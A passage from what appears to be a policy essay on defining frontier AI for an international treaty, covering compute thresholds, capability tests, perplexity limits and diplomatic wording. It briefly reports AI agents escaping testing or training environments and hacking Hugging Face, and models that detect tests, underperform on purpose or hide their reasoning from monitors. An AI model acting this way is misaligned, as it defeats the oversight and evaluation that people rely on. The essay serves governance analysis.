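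### How quickly the same capability gets cheaper

Developers' methods have changed over time, and Ho and colleagues found that b rose by 0.297 a year among models at the frontier. Dividing that by k and converting back from logarithms gives exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, so each year developers could reach a given capability with about a sixth of the compute needed the year before. On that estimate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years.

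The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because k is uncertain. The first two Llama generations implied gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, but the third implied twentyfold, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Their full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Their central estimate rose to ninefold when they looked at the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models.

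Older estimates were lower. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to train AI for some closely watched tasks was falling faster than Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, would suggest. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the gain in training efficiency at threefold a year, which would compound to 27-fold over three years, compared with 216-fold at a rate of sixfold a year.

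The table shows how quickly a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall out of date at several of these rates.

| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP for the same capability after one year | After two years | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 9× | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 13 months |
| 20× | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 9 months |

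Even at the slowest of these rates, a threshold becomes outdated by a factor of ten in about two years. The autonomous weapons experts have just been given about the same amount of time to draft provisions.

Chips get cheaper too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year. This and a sixfold gain in efficiency would together cut the cost of a given capability almost eightfold a year. A training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.6 million in two years, which many more companies and governments could afford. The paper concludes that inspectors would have to monitor more and more compute over time, or start with a large amount.

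Extending these rates much further would be risky, because some new methods help large runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which mixture of experts makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. If many methods work like this, efficiency gains would shrink as developers tried to reproduce a capability with smaller and smaller runs. Ho and colleagues assumed in their equation that gains are the same at every size, and they did not have enough data to test this.

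Their figures also suggest that if states froze the size of training runs, the pace of progress might fall by almost half. Frontier capability has been rising by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would still add about 0.3, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. The effect could be larger if the treaty also limited the compute that researchers use to test new methods. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, although he argues that better algorithms have dominated recent progress.

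### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same disclosure that day. He said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP might miss some highly capable models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

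"Most" is weak evidence because developers also release small, cheap models that nobody expects a frontier treaty to cover. The models that advanced the frontier matter more, but Kaplan did not give a figure for each one. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong that began with *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶. If so, the threshold would have covered the top tier but missed part of the tier just below.

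Nesov had been one of the outsiders who guessed too high. Companies rarely publish the size of their models, so Nesov worked backwards from prices and likely profit margins and estimated that the Opus 4 models had taken about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The guess assumed that each token used 650 billion parameters and that Anthropic trained on 120 tokens per parameter. After the disclosure, Nesov changed these to 450 billion and 60. Putting both guesses into the formula shows how much difference this makes:

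Before: 6 × (6.5 × 10¹¹) × (7.8 × 10¹³) = 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

After: 6 × (4.5 × 10¹¹) × (2.7 × 10¹³) = 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Changing two inputs that outsiders cannot see cut the estimate of the model's training compute to a quarter, from well above 10²⁶ operations to below it.

Nesov also reconsidered how precisely the chips had stored numbers. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips the difference is more than fourfold. An inspector who knew exactly how many chips had run, and for how long, could therefore still misjudge the training compute by a factor of two to four. This is a problem for any treaty that relies on one state estimating another's training runs from outside, but it matters much less if inspectors can read the developer's own records.

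*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left this incident outside the rules. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports only that, according to the state, the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. That could mean either the kind of harm or the size of the model, so the incident is doubtful evidence against compute thresholds.

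### Which operations count

So far the calculations have mostly covered pretraining, but much of the recent progress has come from later stages. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists three Claude models that were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining. On an index of general capability, 3.5 Sonnet scored 130, 3.6 Sonnet 133 and 3.7 Sonnet 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were also about equal after pretraining, but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either but scored 137, lower than o1. A count of pretraining compute alone would probably have ranked GPT-4.5 above o1.

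California's law avoids this mistake by counting the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications" along with the original training run. McCandlish has said that Anthropic's figure also includes post-training. But drafters still have to decide what counts as reinforcement learning compute. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes attempts like the better ones more likely. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training on it takes about six.

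A hypothetical model uses one trillion parameters for each token. It is pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, including 5 trillion generated by an older model with 500 billion parameters. During reinforcement learning, it generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer keeps a tenth of them for training.

| Operations counted | FLOP added | Running total | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | No |
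| Learning from the attempts it keeps | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Writing all the attempts | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.16 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| The older model's writing | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.21 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

California's wording plausibly includes the third row, because the computing for reinforcement learning includes generating the model's attempts. The wording does not mention synthetic data, which is text that another model wrote beforehand. A developer close to the threshold could move work into generating that data.

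In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student picks up some of the teacher's abilities with much less compute. A student with 30 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below either threshold, even if its teacher took 10²⁶. Adding the teacher's compute to the student's total would cover such models, but it would also cover many weak ones, and a developer that used somebody else's model as a teacher might not know the figure. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because the teacher's compute would have distorted their calculation, so their sixfold estimate leaves out one of the least compute-intensive ways to get a capable model.

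Developers can also divide the work. If two teams each train a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then merge the models, the result has taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although neither run reached the threshold. A company might also spread one run across several data centres, or stop at 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, release the model and continue training it the next year. Nesov thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic already continue pretraining older models, presumably for ordinary technical reasons. A cumulative count like California's covers work divided over time, but work divided between places is harder to add up because a cloud company sees only its own customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that software for recognising AI training also becomes less accurate when a developer spreads a run across providers.

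Training compute excludes the compute used to run the finished model, which is tiny by comparison. Models needed 30 million tokens for the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack. Running a model with 400 billion parameters for that many tokens would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly one part in 1.5 million of the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train it.

### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds accept many of these problems. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argues that rules should be proportionate and narrow and that thresholds help to keep them so, but concedes that numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete. On this view, compute only has to separate a few dozen models that deserve testing from the thousands that don't, and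 the tests can then assess how dangerous those models are.

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition burdens fairly harmless models. This does little harm if the burden is only a test. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because then nobody tests it.

A filter at 10²⁶ FLOP was already too high in 2026 because it missed frontier models. Anthropic has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers since June, and McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently. The lower threshold would catch every model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. But Anthropic says only that many of its models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶, so some might fall below 10²⁵ too. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, developers could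 also match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today with less than 10²⁵ in about 15 months. A first filter at 10²⁵ is therefore reasonable only if the treaty's parties can lower it about once a year.

For a ban, compute is much weaker evidence. backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, inferred that secret projects would be easier than supporters of such agreements had assumed. Nesov replied that the difficulty depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Fable took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, a secret project would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. That would take 25,000 H100s nearly four months, by the chip calculation above, and would be difficult to hide. Both of Nesov's numbers are guesses, and efficiency gains at the measured rate would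 soon reduce the compute needed.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at the evaluation group METR who thinks that how well a model predicts text is a measure "directionally much better than just compute", because it reflects better methods as well as bigger training runs.

The filter could also apply to companies. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 69 million H100-hours, which at an assumed $2 an hour would cost roughly $140 million, less than 2% of that quarter's spending. Anthropic would have been hard to miss in a count of total compute, even though many of its models fell below the threshold for a single run.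 This filter would still miss a small group that distilled a large company's model, and it would require governments to look at how companies use their compute between training runs.

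## Tests of capability as a treaty trigger

A treaty could apply to any model that can do certain things, regardless of how a developer built it. Drafters would probably start from the safety frameworks in which the largest AI companies already make promises that depend on what a model can do.

### What drafters have to decide

Drafters first have to name the capability that worries them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that companies specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, and how test results will affect their decisions. It gives the example of a model that can "help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy CBRN weapons" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Like the words "is capable of" in the description of autonomous weapons, this wording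 avoids any argument about the maker's intent. But a chemistry textbook also helps a little, so the threshold means little until someone attaches a measurement to it.

The next choice is which test to use. A multiple-choice exam in virology is cheap to run, but a model that answers the questions correctly may still be little help to an amateur in a laboratory. The Forum describes a more realistic method called threat simulation. Testers ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

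A capability test needs a threshold, and sampling error can leave it unclear whether a model has reached it. Suppose a treaty applies to any model that raises novices' success rate by at least 10 percentage points. Testers recruit 120 people, and 6 of the 60 without the model succeed, compared with 12 of the 60 with it. The measured increase is exactly 10 points, but with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about minus 3 points to plus 23. The developer's government could say that the experiment had shown no effect, while a rival government could say that the true effect might be twice the threshold. Recruiting 1,200 people would narrow the range to between 6 and 14 points, which would still not settle the question. Drafters can't remove this uncertainty, but they can decide in advance who has the burden of proof, for example by applying the treaty unless testers can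 rule out an increase of at least 10 points.

A treaty triggered by capability tests also has to specify which version of the model to test. A public chatbot may refuse to discuss pathogens, but a thief who stole its parameters could train the refusals away.

Choosing who runs the tests is harder between states than within one. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, defines an evaluation as the whole process of measuring performance, including the conditions, the tasks and the grading. A treaty that named only the tasks would let whoever ran the test choose the conditions and the grading. Developers could train their models on published tasks, while keeping the tasks secret would require some governments to trust the ones that held them. Realistic tasks about weapons are also dangerous to share, so the United States and China might each refuse to show the other its best test.

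### What recent tests show

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measured how often AI agents completed real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At least three models had therefore passed 20%, a threshold that would have looked remote to negotiators in October 2025, when it was eight times the best score.

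The 20% mark would still work if states had chosen it because they thought a model that good was dangerous, since it would cover the growing number of dangerous models. But if they had chosen it to single out the most capable models, it would soon be out of date because many ordinary models would reach it.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI describes this happening to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the exam came out in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly, and companies have stopped reporting results. A treaty that covered only models scoring at least 95% on this exam would never apply to any model.

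Losing the easier tests matters because failing one puts an upper limit on a model's danger. A model that fails an easy version of a task almost certainly can't do the real thing. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that companies rely on such limits to justify releasing models, and warns that tests that can provide them are running out. As one remedy, it considers testing models on problems that nobody has solved. That would measure general ability well, but solving an open question in mathematics would show inspectors little about whether a model can help someone grow a virus.

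Benchmark scores can also be a poor guide to performance on practical work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. A trigger based on the index would treat them alike, whereas one set at 75% on the practical tasks would cover only Fable. The tasks all came from one organisation, and the gap might be different on another employer's tasks. Epoch also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to use models as graders to save money.

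How a treaty describes the ability also matters. Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of a leap in its hacking ability. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a clear jump in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much the model had improved in practice at finding them. Under a treaty covering models with "advanced hacking ability", two governments could cite the same review and disagree about whether Mythos qualified. Drafters would do better to name exploitation separately, since an attacker can use flaws that other people have already found and published.

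Outsiders can only partly check a developer's conclusions. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from acting against human intentions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough and less because of safeguards or training. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

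METR saw those examples because Anthropic gave it access. A foreign inspector would need at least as much access, and would have to request it from a company whose government might prefer to refuse.

### Scores below a model's real ability

Elicitation is testers' term for the work of getting a model's best performance. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) describes it as improving the prompts, the tools and the surrounding software that lets a model act as an agent. The paper publishes separate low-elicitation and high-elicitation forecasts for tests of programming, cybersecurity and AI research because the amount of elicitation changes the forecasts so much. Under-elicitation occurs when testers stop too early and record a score below what the model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack would have given false reassurance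 if the model had been given a smaller token budget.

A model's ability can also rise after the test. A model that scores 40%, below a threshold of 50%, may score 60% with the same parameters if somebody later writes better software for it. A treaty would therefore need to require repeat tests, but these won't help much if the developer has already published the parameters.

Some models can also recognise that they are in a test, perhaps because the scenario is too tidy or resembles published examples. They may then behave more cautiously than they would in ordinary use, or do worse at a dangerous task than they could. Testers look for signs of this in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) says that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, because the newest models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do much more without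 writing any of it down. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist and has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

Testers can help reveal a hidden ability by training a copy of the model directly on the task. Even a model that had been performing badly on purpose should then begin to show what it can do. This requires access to the model's parameters, which few companies would willingly give to a foreign government.

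A treaty would also change what developers want from a test. Companies normally publish benchmark results to attract customers, so they try hard to score well. If a high score delayed a release by six months, they would have a reason to try less hard. Most of what researchers know about benchmarks comes from a period when developers had no such reason.

A model that does something dangerous under controlled conditions has shown that it can, but failing a test is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability, because the testers may have been poor. Drafters can therefore be more confident using a test to add models to a treaty's coverage than to exempt them.

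### Why tests come too late for some duties

A capability test needs a trained model, so inspectors could not prove that a company had broken a ban on training until after it had done so. By then the parameters would be on the company's computers, where someone could copy or steal them. Training and testing can also be hazardous. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI paused both for its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment.

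A reliable forecast would solve the problem, but *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* finds that researchers can't yet predict specific abilities from a model's size the way they can predict its pretraining performance. Pachocki describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. This unpredictability is one reason drafters who want to limit training itself tend to choose compute. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, sets its limits in FLOP.

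Inspectors could also test copies of a model that the developer saves partway through training. But a copy saved during pretraining has had no reinforcement learning, so it would probably do badly at tasks the finished model could manage. Inspectors would have to give each copy brief post-training first, and would still tend to underestimate what the finished model can do.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

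In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measurement that developers can take while pretraining is still under way. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. For each token, the model gives a probability to the one that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ:

Perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. These multiply to 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, which is the model's perplexity. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect one would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers often use loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is 1.39 for the weaker model and 0.69 for the better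 one. Lower numbers mean better prediction, so a limit would forbid scores below a certain value.

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a huge amount of text, so developers should track how good that predictor is. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) quote the central idea, which is that developers would accept "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

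OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin reports that they called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" and said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say where that limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the post with the same title, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is a little harsh for an opening proposal, but a treaty could not leave all three questions open.

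Loss is attractive as a treaty trigger because a rule based on it could require developers to stop a training run partway through. They can forecast loss from smaller runs and measure it as training goes on.

Anthropic's Kaplan welcomed the publication of OpenAI's figures but raised three objections, mainly that perplexity leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the losses behind o1's lead over GPT-4.5 and adds o3, which scored higher still. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index. The last column shows the effect of a hypothetical rule against losses below 0.89.

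| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Would the rule block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | No |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | No |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | No |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 | Yes |

The rule would block GPT-4.5 and allow o3, which is more capable. A model that predicts text very well is probably at least fairly capable, but one that predicts it less well may be even more capable after further training. Loss therefore gives a lower bound on capability, as Kaplan puts it, but setting a limit requires an upper bound.

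Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's published figures show little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A pretraining limit set just above GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made up to late 2025. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already criticised frontier AI laws for assuming that more capable models come from larger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to other methods.

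Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make their models' perplexity look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter, because one of the probabilities would be zero. Making the letter very unlikely would also work. If the four-token passage above had a fifth token containing a Z, and the model gave it a probability of one in a million, its perplexity would rise from 4 to about 48. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice crude tricks. They are less sure about changes a company might make for good reasons, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once. Auditors would have to read the training code and data to judge these changes, which removes much of the appeal of a single number.

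The third objection is that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this carries a greater risk of models departing from what people intend, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

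A smaller difficulty is comparing models from different companies, because perplexity depends on how each developer divides text into tokens. If another model treated the four-token passage as two tokens and gave the whole passage the same probability, 1/256, its perplexity would be 16 instead of 4, even though it predicted the text equally well. Researchers can correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble a shared set of texts.

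Pachocki had conceded that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress it misses, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models of any perplexity improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (plausibly 35% to 75%) would have continued under a perplexity cap. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Companies that faced a cap would presumably put more effort into post-training, so the slowdown could be smaller.

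Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap, though they prefer other ways of slowing development. They worry that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, so capabilities could jump quickly if the cap rose or a company broke it. The same danger applies to most limits on AI, including a compute threshold, since researchers would keep improving their methods.

Kaplan would supplement perplexity with a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. These additions would correct the ranking of o3 and GPT-4.5, but most of them need a trained model, which brings back the timing problem. The overall score would also need a version that everybody can use. According to notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's index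 relies on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones.

### Duties that a test could trigger

Capability tests work best as triggers for restrictions on release, because the model already exists, nobody outside the company has it, and the public can wait for the result. If the duty is to delay release, a wrong result does limited damage because the company can test again. European regulators can already consider criteria other than compute when deciding which models pose systemic risk.

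A test could also trigger limits on how a company uses a model internally. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. States could require a similar wait for every model above a compute threshold, run the tests during it, and extend it for any model that proved good at AI research. Other states would find the wait harder to verify than a ban on release, since they can see a public product but not what a company does with a model on its own computers.

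Test results are a more awkward trigger for security against theft, because a company can't properly protect a model's parameters in the few days between finishing training and getting the results, and a thief could steal them in that time. The treaty would have to require strong security from the start, based on planned compute, and let the company relax it if the tests found nothing dangerous. The company should relax it slowly, because a model's failure on a test is only weak evidence that it lacks the capability.

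A capability test can't trigger a duty that applies before the tested model is trained, but it could trigger a limit on the next model. For example, a company whose current model passed a test of hacking ability would have to show that it had certain safeguards before it began pretraining a more capable one. Pachocki has asked for something close to this, in which auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce the companies' now voluntary frameworks as compulsory conditions for further development.

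This avoids the timing problem only if each generation of models is not too far ahead of the last. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen so fast that states would have to set the pass mark well below the level they feared. They would also have to define "a more capable model" before anyone had trained it, and would probably need compute or perplexity to do so.

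## Descriptions in words in declarations and official texts

Governments' joint declarations on AI mostly describe the technology in words rather than with numbers or tests. Most of these texts require very little of the states that accept them.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Bletchley Declaration said that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, which it described as "highly capable general-purpose AI models, including foundation models" that "could perform a wide variety of tasks". It also included "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". The description requires the AI to "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", but the wording leaves unclear whether this condition applies to narrow AI as well or only to the general-purpose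 models.

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. It was easy to sign because they promised to study the risks together and did not have to treat any particular model differently. The wording also did not settle the questions most likely to divide them.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Their definition reuses most of the Bletchley wording but leaves out narrow AI and refers to "the most advanced models" without the word "today's". Read literally, the Bletchley text compares every later model with those of November 2023, so any model as good as GPT-4 would always count as frontier AI. By late 2026, that would include many small, cheap models. The Seoul definition compares models with the most advanced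 ones at the time, so it no longer covers models at GPT-4's level. In a treaty, including "today's" could determine whether dozens of developers had any duties.

Ministers at Seoul also issued their own statement, which described dangerous abilities more concretely, such as the ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed it. China took part in the summit but did not sign, perhaps because of the more specific wording, though it could have had other reasons.

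### Broader subjects and more governments

The UN General Assembly chose a much wider subject for its first resolution on AI, which the United States drafted. The resolution passed without a vote in March 2024, with more than 120 co-sponsors. It covers "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems in general, but only in "the non-military domain". The Assembly kept the same limit in August 2025 when it created a scientific panel and a regular international dialogue on AI. Leaving out military AI presumably made agreement easier for governments whose armed forces already use it. The line between military and non-military AI would be harder to draw in a treaty on frontier AI, because the same general-purpose model can serve both a hospital and an army.

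Broad wording does not guarantee signatures. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, endorsed a non-binding statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Although precise wording can put off reluctant governments, vague wording can also put off those that want precise commitments.

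Two Asian meetings in July 2026 also used broad wording. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026) describes AI as "completely reconfiguring economic and social development" and calls for developing countries to benefit equally. Representatives of more than 100 countries and international organisations attended the Shanghai conference, but a chair's statement needs no signatures. The following week, ministers from APEC, the Asia-Pacific forum whose members include the United States and China, agreed to promote "digital and AI technologies", according to *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (王, 2026). That phrase covers digital technology in general, which suits a promise to promote something but would be useless for deciding which models to inspect.

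Finland and Norway's more recent Call for Control of Frontier AI Models returns to the term "frontier". It has backing from signatories in 29 countries and from the European Commission. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) quotes the Call's proposal for an institution able to "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Bello argues that states can't act together on a threshold unless they have defined it together and know that a model has crossed it. The Call's supporters could answer that the institution might define the thresholds. That would be a sensible division of work, but some governments that support the Call might then oppose the thresholds.

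### The dispute over "super intelligence"

On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI. According to ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term 'super intelligence' not 'artificial intelligence'* (2026), Trump said that "artificial" makes the technology sound "fake" and that "super" is much more accurate. The same day, an official at the State Department bureau in charge of US missions to the UN and other international bodies told staff to change the term in all "documents and positions". The instruction therefore reached the diplomats who would negotiate any UN text on AI.

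An executive order followed on 29 September. According to Bello, it justifies the change by saying that frontier systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". But it defines "super intelligence" as "the technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'". The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that this takes in the existing statutory definition. Under that definition, AI is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The new term therefore covers even a spam filter, which predicts whether a message is junk, although the stated reason for the change concerns the most advanced systems.

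Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the term already had another meaning. Bello cites the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who uses it for AI that is "smarter than humans across the board", a level AI has yet to reach. Bello objects that if every AI system is called super intelligence, the term can no longer mark a line beyond which more capable systems need closer checks. Using the term this way also suggests that AI has already reached the highest level.

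I think the objection is right about the word but overstates how much a treaty needs it. Drafters can define any term they like in the treaty's text, and "frontier AI" is still available. Existing proposals that use the old sense face a greater difficulty. For example, researchers have drafted a treaty to prevent the premature creation of artificial superintelligence. Under the American definition, a ban on superintelligence would be a ban on all AI, which hardly any government would consider.

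The American definition may also change. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition. A definition reserved for systems above some level of ability would answer much of Bello's criticism. Wiley expects the draft to build on Kratsios's speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September, in which he argued that governments should avoid new international structures that could hold back innovation. Trump had gone further the day before, calling international control of AI a "globalist scheme", according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). An administration with these views has little reason to write a definition that other governments could use as a trigger.

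Washington then asked other governments to adopt the term "super intelligence". 金融界's *美国推动全球"AI"改口"SI"，谋求写入国际货币基金组织声明* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, says that the US Treasury wanted the term in a consensus statement by the International Monetary Fund's steering committee, which was meeting in Bangkok. Erin Browne, the Treasury official responsible for international affairs, said the term described the technology more accurately and that spreading its use was an American priority. One possible compromise was to write "new technologies" instead of either term. If members could not agree, the committee's chair could still publish a statement summarising their views.

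The chair published such a statement on 17 October. It said that "advanced intelligence technologies" had boosted investment and trade but also carried risks, according to The Straits Times' *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, 'advanced intelligence' risks* (2026). The committee has often fallen back on a chair's statement since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so this one doesn't prove that the dispute over the word prevented consensus. The phrase is an example of constructive ambiguity, since it avoids both contested terms but its first two words have the initials AI. It worked because the sentence described an economic trend. If members had been promising to report every advanced intelligence technology, they would have had to address what "advanced" meant.

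### What the autumn's diplomacy covered

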